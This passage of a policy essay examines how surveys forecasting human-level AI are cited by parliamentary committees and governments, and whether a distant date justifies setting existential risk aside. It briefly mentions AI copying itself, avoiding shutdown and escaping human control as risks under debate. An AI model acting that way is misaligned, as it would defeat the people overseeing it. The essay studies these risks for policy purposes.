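A select committee opens an inquiry by publishing its terms of reference, which set out what it wants to know, and inviting anyone to send in written evidence. *Good Evidence* (Geddes, 2023) describes what happens next, using interviews with 26 MPs and 24 House of Commons officials. One official defined evidence as material "designed solely for the committee's terms of reference". An MP complained about academics who simply summarise their recent papers. The Lords inquiry covered the next three years, and one survey gave 2029, only about three years after that period, as the date by which there was a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI. But the survey's median date was 2060, which can easily make it look irrelevant to an inquiry with such a short horizon.

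Officials may have to read 500 or 600 pages of submissions for one inquiry. MPs told Geddes that they skim these or "cherry pick", and rely on staff to condense them into briefing papers. Staff judge a submission mainly by who sent it, but also consider the sender's motives and whether the content will interest members. Some follow up important footnotes, but they have little time to do so. One official described starting with the government's evidence, then reading the main organisations in the field, then anyone those organisations mention. Someone who works in that order will find a government summary of a survey before the survey itself, and may never reach the survey.

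*The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (Kenny, Rose and colleagues, 2017) found the same reliance on trusted names. The researchers surveyed or interviewed 157 people and followed two bills and two select committees, one of them in the Lords. When 88 people ranked their reasons for using a piece of research, the credibility of the source came first and relevance second. People in Parliament generally did not distinguish between types of research, and Kenny and colleagues take this as a sign that people there know little about methods. Such readers are unlikely to ask how a survey defined human-level AI, especially if they found its result in a government paper.

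Committees also choose whom to hear in person. Geddes (2018), in *Committee Hearings of the UK Parliament*, counted 3,225 witnesses at 1,238 Commons hearings in the 2013–14 session. About 37 per cent came from the civil service and other public bodies, and 8 per cent from universities. Nearly half of the witnesses from outside government and the public sector were based in London. Geddes attributes the pattern partly to short notice, the need for political balance and a preference for people who are comfortable in front of politicians. Berry and Kippin, in *Parliamentary select committees*, counted 583 witnesses across both Houses and found that 41 per cent came from the public sector, largely because most Commons committees shadow a government department. The mix is probably different in the Lords.

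Oral evidence counts for more than written evidence when staff draft the report. They look through the hearing transcripts for quotations, and one MP told Geddes that "you can't rely on evidence which you haven't actually taken as a committee". This puts surveys at a disadvantage, because a committee cannot invite 738 anonymous respondents to a hearing. A single witness with a memorable sentence may get more space in the report than all of them. The preference has some merit, because members can ask a witness to justify a date, which survey respondents never have to do.

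Members then have to agree on the text, and vague words make that easier. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) argues that the panel's authors use phrases such as "very likely" partly to bridge their own disagreements. Committee members who put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1, 1 and 4 per cent could all sign a report that calls it "remote".

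### How citation can change a claim

Once a claim is in print, other writers can cite it without looking at the evidence. For example, many specialists believed that beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also damages muscle in patients with inclusion body myositis. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced this claim through 242 medical papers. Four influential papers, all from one laboratory, had data that supported it, and six had data that weakened or contradicted it. The four received 94 per cent of the citations to these ten.

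Review articles then multiplied the effect. If paper C cites B, and B cites A, there are three chains: C to B, B to A, and C to A through B. The 675 citations that Greenberg collected formed more than 220,000 supporting chains, and 63 per cent of them ran through a single review article that had no data of its own. Some claims also became more certain as they were cited. One paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it as showing that the deposits do come first.

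In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in a literature that includes World Bank and United Nations reports. They collected 3,693 documents on the claims that irrigation produces 40 per cent of the world's crops and accounts for 70 per cent of freshwater withdrawals. Only about 1.5 per cent of the documents cited in support had original data. Puy and colleagues' own calculations gave ranges of 18 to 50 per cent for crops and 45 to 90 per cent for water. Writers had changed "40–45%" to 40, a share of calories to a share of food, and water withdrawn to water consumed, although much of the water that farmers withdraw flows back. Policy documents rarely cited any source for the numbers.

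The Lords committee made the same kind of change when it shortened "greater than 10%" to "10 per cent". The White House's consensus resembles the citation chains for irrigation claims that end in a document without data. Unlike the claims in both scientific cases, the Lords committee's figure can be traced to real questionnaires in two steps, so it was based on evidence and lost only some of its meaning. Greenberg and Puy's team each followed claims that turned out to have thin support, so their results show how distortion happens but not how common it is.

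### Why cite a summary at all?

A Commons committee has about six permanent staff, according to Geddes, and they cannot check every source in 600 pages. The civil servants who write a government paper usually have more time and specialist help, and colleagues review their work before publication. In this case they described the surveys more carefully than the committee later did. A committee that scrutinises the government also needs to know what ministers have read about AI timelines, and a government paper is the best source for that.

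This is a good reason to cite the paper, but a weaker reason to take a number from it unchecked. Reviewers can check what the civil servants wrote, but they can't foresee how someone else will shorten it. A committee can limit its checks to the few numbers that support its conclusions. The Lords committee had only one such number on existential risk, and comparing it with the three surveys behind it would probably have taken an afternoon.

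### What readers understand by "very unlikely"

Readers can misread a forecast that reaches the final draft intact if the drafters express its probability in words. Budescu, Broomell and Por gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the climate panel's 2007 report and asked what probability the authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only words, some could also open the panel's definitions, and some saw a numerical range beside each phrase. The table combines the first two groups, whose answers were similar.

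| Phrase | Panel's definition | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, numbers beside the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the median reader took "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean the same thing. When the sentence included numbers, 41 per cent of estimates still fell outside the IPCC's definitions, down from 53 per cent. A larger study, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), reported similar results from almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended.

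Readers also interpret British official language in different ways. The Lords committee called sudden leaps in AI capability a "realistic possibility". In an online quiz by Kucharski, described in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* and taken by more than 5,000 people, that phrase produced the widest spread of answers of any tested.

If readers interpret "remote chance" as the Illinois volunteers interpreted "very unlikely", many will think the committee meant a probability much higher than the yardstick's 0 to 5 per cent. Ministers and officials who use the yardstick at work may interpret it more accurately than campus volunteers, but this is uncertain. Budescu and colleagues also advise report writers to attach probabilities only to precisely defined events. Otherwise, two readers may disagree about what counts as a "large" change in ocean currents before they even consider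 how likely it is. It is at least as unclear what would count as "existential risks" materialising.

### Deciding, or defending a decision

Officials can use a forecast to decide what to do or to support a decision they have already made. Kenny and colleagues found both uses in Parliament, where people used research to inform their opinions, to back up existing ones and to score political points. The political scientist Christina Boswell adds a further use, making an organisation look well informed. In *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (2008), she proposes signs for telling these uses apart.

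| Purpose of the research | What shapes the research | Decision-makers' interest in it | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| To decide | What the organisation needs to do better | Close | No particular reason to seek it |
| To look well informed | What outsiders expect to see | Slight | Wide |
| To support a position | The points in dispute | In helpful findings, less in methods | Selective |

Boswell expects the last use to occur where people disagree about policy but accept that expert evidence should settle the matter. The dispute about AI risk fits that description fairly well, since both sides cite surveys against each other. However, her research was on immigration policy, and she allows in *Why 'real' policy impact is so difficult to evidence* (2014) that such uses may be less common in more technical fields.

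The White House did not base its policy on superintelligence on a survey. It is harder to tell whether the Lords committee used surveys to form its view or to support one it already held. The committee showed little interest in how the surveys worked, which would be expected if it wanted support, but an open-minded official with a deadline might have written the same thing.

Dated drafts and briefing papers would be better evidence, because they could show whether the conclusion came before the figure. An organisation's response to a changed forecast is also evidence. AI Impacts' median date moved thirteen years earlier in January 2024, and a body that had based its priorities on the old date should at least have reconsidered them. Ten months later, the Lords committee's chair told the House that the committee's assessment "looks sound". This suggests that the date had never mattered much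 to the committee, though she may have looked at the new survey and found it unpersuasive.

A survey's absence from a report is little evidence of whether it influenced policy. As Boswell points out, politicians like to advertise research that supports them, but have less reason to mention research that changed their minds. A department could have moved money into AI safety because of a forecast it never cited.

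### Keeping a forecast's meaning

An official who wanted to pass on the 2023 survey faithfully could write something like this:

In October 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers who had published at leading venues when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast of the 1,714 who answered gave a 10 per cent chance of this happening by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. About 15 per cent of those invited took part in the survey. The department will review these figures by next December.

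With a reference to the survey, this passage gives the definition, the date, the sample, the probability of early arrival and a deadline for checking again. It is four sentences long, compared with the Lords committee's one, but a reader could not mistake it for an industry forecast or a prediction that nothing will happen before 2047.

Several organisations already do parts of this. The British government's discussion paper cited the original surveys and gave their response rates. The Forecasting Research Institute publishes 25 and 75 per cent dates alongside its median, and states the condition attached to them. The climate panel prints its table of definitions in every report, and GO-Science printed the yardstick in its annex. However, the Illinois experiment suggests that a separate table helps much less than putting the numbers in the sentence. Budescu also proposes redrawing the climate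 panel's categories to match ordinary usage. In his test, about 40 per cent of answers from Australian and British readers fitted the new definitions, compared with 26 per cent for the panel's.

Forecasters recheck forecasts more often than the bodies that quote them do. The AI Futures Project and LEAP both do so regularly, whereas a parliamentary committee usually moves on to another inquiry. A committee could, however, ask the responsible department to recheck the forecasts and set a date for the reply.

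Editors who shorten the passage for an executive summary should cut the response rate before the definition or the 10 per cent date. Omitting the response rate may lead readers to trust the forecast a little too much, but they will misunderstand what the researchers predicted if they don't know the other two.

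## Whether a distant date justifies setting existential risk aside

A minister can receive a forecast with its definition, date and early tail intact and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The tempting conclusion is that a danger so far away can wait. In full, the argument is:

1. Human-level AI is unlikely to arrive within N years.
2. AI cannot cause an existential catastrophe before it reaches human level.
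3. If human-level AI does get close, governments will have enough warning and enough time to prepare.
4. So existential risk from AI should not shape policy now.

Official reports give a value for N, such as the 20 years in the White House covering letter or the ten in the Lords report, but seldom spell out the middle steps of the argument. Researchers leave them out too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people who work on or study machine learning, 42 per cent of whom agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about".

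The case for setting existential risk aside depends mostly on the claim that there will be warning and enough time to respond. A government that was sure of both could wait even if human-level AI was likely within ten years. Without that assurance, even 40 years might be too short if protections took 50 years to develop.

### Will protections be ready first?

Almost anything is unlikely within a short enough period. Suppose that human-level AI, if it doesn't yet exist, has a 2 per cent chance of arriving in any given year. The chance within three years is about 6 per cent, so a committee could truthfully call it unlikely, and later committees could say the same every three years. But the chance over 30 years is about 45 per cent, and ministers who put off preparing each time for that reason would never have begun.

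A better choice of N depends on the lead time L, the number of years it takes to develop protections and put them in place once work begins. Let F(t) be the probability that human-level AI arrives by year t. If work starts in year s, the protections are ready in year s + L, and the probability that human-level AI arrives first is F(s + L).

Nobody knows what L is. Five years might be enough to pass a law requiring safety tests and to train the people who run them. An international agreement with inspectors could easily take 15. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who oppose treating AI like nuclear weapons, point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that enforcing nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy.

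The newest survey available in early 2024 gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. A straight line between these points rises by two percentage points a year, so the chance of HLMI by 2029, F(2029), is 10 + 2 × 2 = 14 per cent, and F(2039) is 10 + 12 × 2 = 34 per cent. The table gives the chance of being too late for three starting dates. The last figure is only approximate because it lies just beyond the end of the line.

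| Work starts in | Protections take 5 years | Protections take 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 14% | 34% |
| 2029 | 24% | 44% |
| 2034 | 34% | Just over 50% |

A minister can also choose an acceptable risk that protections will come too late, and work back to a start date. On this line, the chance that human-level AI has arrived reaches 20 per cent in 2032. A government that accepts a 20 per cent risk would therefore have to start by 2027 if protections take five years, and by 2017 if they take 15. The same calculation with Müller and Bostrom's medians, which the White House report cited in 2016, gives a deadline of about 2011 for the longer lead time. A reader who saw only "50 per cent by 2040" would not have known that this deadline had already passed.

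### What a delay costs

A government choosing when to start needs to know how much difference an earlier start would make. In the table, waiting from 2024 to 2029 adds ten percentage points to the chance of being late, whichever lead time is right, because the table uses a straight line. In general, a delay matters only if human-level AI arrives after the protections would have been ready had work started now, but before they are ready if it starts later.

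The forecast curves of Ada and Ben, the invented forecasters who share a median date of 2050, aren't straight lines. Suppose they are advising a government in 2020 that is considering delaying work until 2030.

| Protections take | The delay matters if AI arrives in | Ada's probability | Ben's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2030–2040 | 20% | 8% |
| 20 years | 2040–2050 | 20% | 40% |

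Ada has more reason than Ben to start at once if protections take ten years, but Ben has more reason if they take 20. Ben gives human-level AI only a 10 per cent chance of arriving in the next 20 years, but thinks it will probably arrive in the decade or so after that. By then, a government that started in 2020 would be protected, while one that started in 2030 might not be. The government cannot work this out from Ada and Ben's shared median date. The early tail alone is not enough either, because the middle of the curve also matters when the lead time is long.

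To estimate the risk of catastrophe, a minister has to multiply the chance of being late by the chance that human-level AI turns out catastrophically if protections aren't ready. With AI Impacts' median of 5 per cent for the second figure, starting in 2024 leaves a risk of 0.7 per cent for the short lead time and 1.7 per cent for the long one. Waiting until 2029 adds half a percentage point, or 1 in 200. The 5 per cent may be too low for this purpose, because some respondents probably assumed that people would take precautions.

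Estimates of the danger vary much more than estimates of the date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in 2023 in which 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to find out why. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by people in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. By the end, the median concerned participant put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12 per cent.

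These estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, whereas tripling the lead time from 5 to 15 years multiplies the chance of being late by about two and a half. The two groups also gave almost the same chance, 88 and 90 per cent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant cognitive domains, so a better forecast of that milestone would do little to settle their disagreement.

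### Before and after human level

The date of human-level AI is useful for planning only if the danger starts at about that time. It could start earlier, because human-level AI has to do every task, while someone trying to make a biological weapon needs help with only a few. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 73 per cent of respondents thought that AI helping dangerous groups to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years.

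Even Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to change the economy slowly, do not expect misuse to be as slow. A hospital has to test a new system, train its staff and satisfy regulators, but an attacker can skip all of this. They add that a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, which a chatbot cannot supply. These requirements make an attack less likely, but a chatbot might still help a group that already had a laboratory. Most such attacks would also fall far short of an existential catastrophe, so the premise that a distant date for human-level AI makes the danger distant is more plausible for extinction than for mass death.

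The danger could also start some time after human-level AI arrives. Some of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project argued that AI would need strong physical as well as cognitive abilities to do severe harm. They also thought that a "long tail" of tasks might still require people. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI, and a 60 per cent chance within 30 years. If the danger comes only from AI that is vastly better than humans, governments may have decades after human-level AI to prepare, though a 10 per cent chance of having two years or less is hard to ignore.

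### Waiting for the canaries

Etzioni's proposal to watch for canaries, the early signs of human-level AI, is the most developed case that there will be time to respond. *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. One limited version is the Winograd schema, a sentence such as "The vase didn't fit in the box because it was too small", where the reader must decide whether "it" is the vase or the box. The full Turing test is not on the list because it would be too late to respond once a machine had passed it.

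This plan is attractive because nobody has to forecast the date of human-level AI, but it does require forecasting whether the warning will come early enough. If the canary collapses W years before human-level AI, governments take R years to agree that the warning is real, and the lead time is L years, the plan works only if W is at least R + L. For example, if agreement takes three years and the lead time is five, the canary has to collapse at least eight years ahead. Etzioni did not estimate any of these numbers.

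Winograd schemas have not served as much of a warning. A comment on *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a jump in accuracy from 63 to 71 per cent, compared with about 92 per cent for people, as an example of how fast progress can be. Language models have since matched people on these sentences, but no government changed course because of it. The commenter had reasonably said that such a result would not be very impressive, because engineers can tune a program to so narrow a test. Either ministers missed a real warning, or the test was a poor one and they have less reason to trust other proposed warning signs.

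Better warning signs may be possible. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes asking experts to name milestones and then map which abilities depend on which others. An ability that many others depend on is a better warning sign than an impressive one that few depend on. Governments could agree in advance what to do when AI acquires it, which would shorten R.

Early warning signs are no use if only the AI company can see them. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote the joint statement *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with members of the AI Futures Project, who expect superhuman AI much sooner than they do. Both groups agree that a rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and they want information about new capabilities, safety incidents and test results to reach the public quickly.

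Governments may also see a warning and fail to act. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the United States had still taken no concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, although both sides of the debate support these measures. They blame accumulated vetoes and procedures. If governments are this slow with measures that few people oppose, they will probably not act quickly on contested ones.

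### The case for waiting

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that research may show the risk of AI catastrophically pursuing the wrong goals was never real. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements soon ruled out an impact, and a government that had rushed to build a spacecraft to deflect the asteroid would have wasted the money.

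Many AI researchers have thought the problem was real but could wait. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, 70 per cent of respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey agreed that Russell's argument about machines with the wrong goals raised at least a moderately important problem. Only about 8 per cent thought working on it was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. By 2023 that share had risen to 31 per cent. The blog's charitable explanation is that respondents saw little point in starting yet, and its less charitable one is that they had not followed their beliefs to the obvious conclusion.

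Early work can also address the wrong threat, because researchers who don't yet know how a dangerous system would be built may spend years protecting against a design that nobody uses. Regulation can go wrong in the same way. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government, fearing that encryption would help criminals, once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

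A hypothetical example shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose governments are considering a measure that has a 50 per cent chance of preventing an AI catastrophe and is otherwise useless, and five more years of research would show whether it works. Waiting gives them a 50 per cent chance of saving the whole cost. But it also adds ten percentage points to the chance that the measure comes too late, as calculated earlier, which matters only if the measure works and a catastrophe would otherwise occur. The table shows how bad a catastrophe would have to be to justify the cost of starting immediately, measured in years of world economic output (about $110 trillion a year).

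| Cost of the measure | If the chance of catastrophe is 5% | If it is 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 2 months of output | 8 years |
| $10 trillion | 18 years | 760 years |

Human extinction would destroy far more than eight years of output, so even the sceptics should start on the cheap measure. Someone who accepts the 5 per cent figure would probably also want to start on the expensive one, which might be a long halt to AI development. Sceptics could reasonably wait on that, because governments ordinarily discount the distant future, and on that basis the entire future may be worth less than 760 years of present output. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for costly restrictions than for research, testing and monitoring.

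The example favours waiting in one respect, because it assumes that five years will settle the question. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two groups, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. Astronomers could wait for YR4 because they knew which measurements would settle the matter, but nobody has found equivalent measurements for AI.

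Waiting also works best when people can correct a mistake afterwards. The encryption rules did harm while they lasted, but governments could repeal them, whereas extinction is irreversible. Restrictions can also be hard to undo. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that controls on AI would permanently expand the state's power over what people may build, publish and research. This is a good reason to give emergency powers an expiry date, but it does not make excessive restriction as bad as extinction.

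### Present harms and made-up numbers

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, would object to the whole calculation. In the group's position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that surveys of AI scientists collect personal judgments, and that putting these into formulas makes a guess look like a measurement. They say that in such a calculation even a 1 per cent chance of extinction will outweigh every present injustice, because it is multiplied by a nearly infinite number of future people.

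The critics are right that the probabilities are personal judgments, and the second digit of 0.12 per cent is too uncertain to base a budget on. The objection about infinity applies to some arguments for reducing existential risk, but not to the example above, which counts no future generations and compares the harm with ordinary economic output. The argument for dismissing the risk also relies on a personal judgment, because anyone who says human-level AI is too unlikely to matter is estimating its probability, though less openly.

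Loi and colleagues also object to treating AGI as inevitable, because policy must then adapt to a date that it could instead choose. The lead-time formula has this gap, since it takes F as given. A government that can slow the development of AI may be able to make up for a late start. This objection supports the case for strict controls on advanced AI at least as much as the case for discussing other issues.

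They worry mainly that catastrophic risks get attention that present harms need, and they cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy has given to AI safety research. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) also accepts that advanced AI could pose extreme risks, but argues that more urgent harms should come first, especially when researchers have limited resources. This rule is sensible if the people studying extreme risks would otherwise work on discrimination, surveillance or fraud, and if work on the later danger can safely be postponed.

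The evidence that attention has shifted is mixed. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) reports that papers on topics such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. It also cites more than 400 people working on responsible AI at Microsoft alone, and estimates that companies employed about 125 researchers in total on existential risk and alignment. The figure of 125 is a rough projection from a 2022 estimate, and the AI Futures Project has an interest in the comparison. But if the figure is even roughly right, existential risk had not displaced research on present harms, though it may still have displaced discussion of them in speeches and at summits.

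AlgorithmWatch's best argument is that protecting elections and courts now is one way to prepare for later dangers, so present and future risks need not compete. Violations of rights can weaken democracies, and weak democracies may be unable to cooperate against a larger threat. AlgorithmWatch acknowledges that this idea needs more research.

### Resilience and the reply

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should take some action before the evidence is available, but in *AI as Normal Technology* they reject cost-benefit calculations based on the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from many past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but there is no record or reliable model of AI catastrophes. They also think a state can't legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can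 reject.

They would aim instead for resilience, a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it whatever the cause. Many of the policies they list make sense on almost any view of AI. These include funding research on risks, building early-warning systems, protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report accidents and hiring technical experts into government. Their 2026 essay adds better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help against a biological attack whether or not the attacker used AI.

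Other policies, such as releasing powerful models openly, suit only one view of the future. Open release spreads defensive tools and stops a few companies from gaining too much power if AI is a normal technology, but it makes the problem worse if AI may escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing such policies cautiously while getting better at changing course. But nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, so here their plan depends on Etzioni's assumption that the warning will come before the irreversible step.

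The AI Futures Project disputes the distinction between speculative and non-speculative risks. Narayanan and Kapoor call nuclear war non-speculative, but forecasters on the website Metaculus disagree widely about how likely it is. A quarter of them put the chance before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter at 40 per cent or more. Nuclear war and AI therefore differ only in how speculative they are. The AI Futures Project also points out that nobody has a precise model of how AI might erode social trust, a risk that Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously.

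The AI Futures Project compares the dismissal of speculative risks to the early days of COVID-19. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described a dispute between people who extrapolated the growth in cases and people who trusted that very bad outcomes are rare. The second group turned out to be badly wrong. The project concludes that great uncertainty about a situation is no reason to treat it as safe. That is sound, but one case chosen with hindsight is little evidence of how often alarms are justified. The project itself mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, which was unfounded.

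The AI Futures Project lists four slow crises that people wish earlier generations had tackled: climate change, US government debt, antibiotic resistance and the shortage of housing in big cities. It argues that some basic precautions would be worth taking for our children even if transformative AI is 50 or 100 years away, though it accepts that distant risks are harder to foresee and prevent. But in all four examples, people understood the problem fairly early and found it expensive or unpopular to act. The examples therefore give more reason to doubt that governments will respond to a warning than to prepare for a danger that nobody yet understands.

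The two teams are closer on policy than on dates. At the time of their joint statement, the three members of the AI Futures Project had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Yet all five supported independent audits, whistleblower protection, research on aligning AI with human values and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Accepting the later date therefore gives a minister no reason to reject any of these proposals.

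*Radical Optionality* makes a similar case for building up the government's ability to act before deciding how to use it. It assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years and deep uncertainty about what such AI could do. Inspectors and engineers are useful in many possible futures, and a government that already has them can introduce stricter measures sooner if it later decides to.

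### Soon does not mean dangerous

People who worry about AI can make the opposite mistake of treating a short timeline as proof of high risk. Slate Star Codex points out that someone can, without contradiction, expect AI very soon and think it perfectly safe, or expect it much later and want to start preparing immediately. It reports earlier research in which short timelines and high risk estimates were "only modestly correlated".

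In Field's survey, 42 per cent of respondents thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, but 77 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19 per cent must have agreed with both statements. They may have been thinking of catastrophes caused by AI less capable than AGI, or have thought that a few specialists should worry about the risks so that others don't have to.

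In some groups, the belief that AGI is too distant to worry about tends to go with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), the AI safety researchers in Field's survey averaged 1.9 on the first belief and 1.6 on the second, while academics averaged 3.2 and 3.3. But the survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that supported it. People who fear AI are also more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so the pattern does not show that changing when people expect AGI would change their view of the danger.

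The Forecasting Research Institute's project is more revealing because it asked about several dates. Its concerned and sceptical groups agreed that AI would probably surpass people at most cognitive work this century, but the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Timelines therefore matter to their disagreement, but the relevant milestone is much later than the one most surveys ask about. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. Many of the sceptics saw the danger as distant but still serious.

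An earlier expected date for human-level AI justifies a higher estimate of risk only if it leaves too little time to prepare protections. Suppose that human-level AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe without protections and a 1 per cent chance with them, and that the protections will be ready in 2034. A forecaster who changes the expected date from 2047 to 2030 should raise the estimated risk from 1 to 5 per cent. If the protections will be ready by 2028, the new date makes no difference. For someone who puts the risk at 0.12 per cent even without protections, the earlier date adds little risk.
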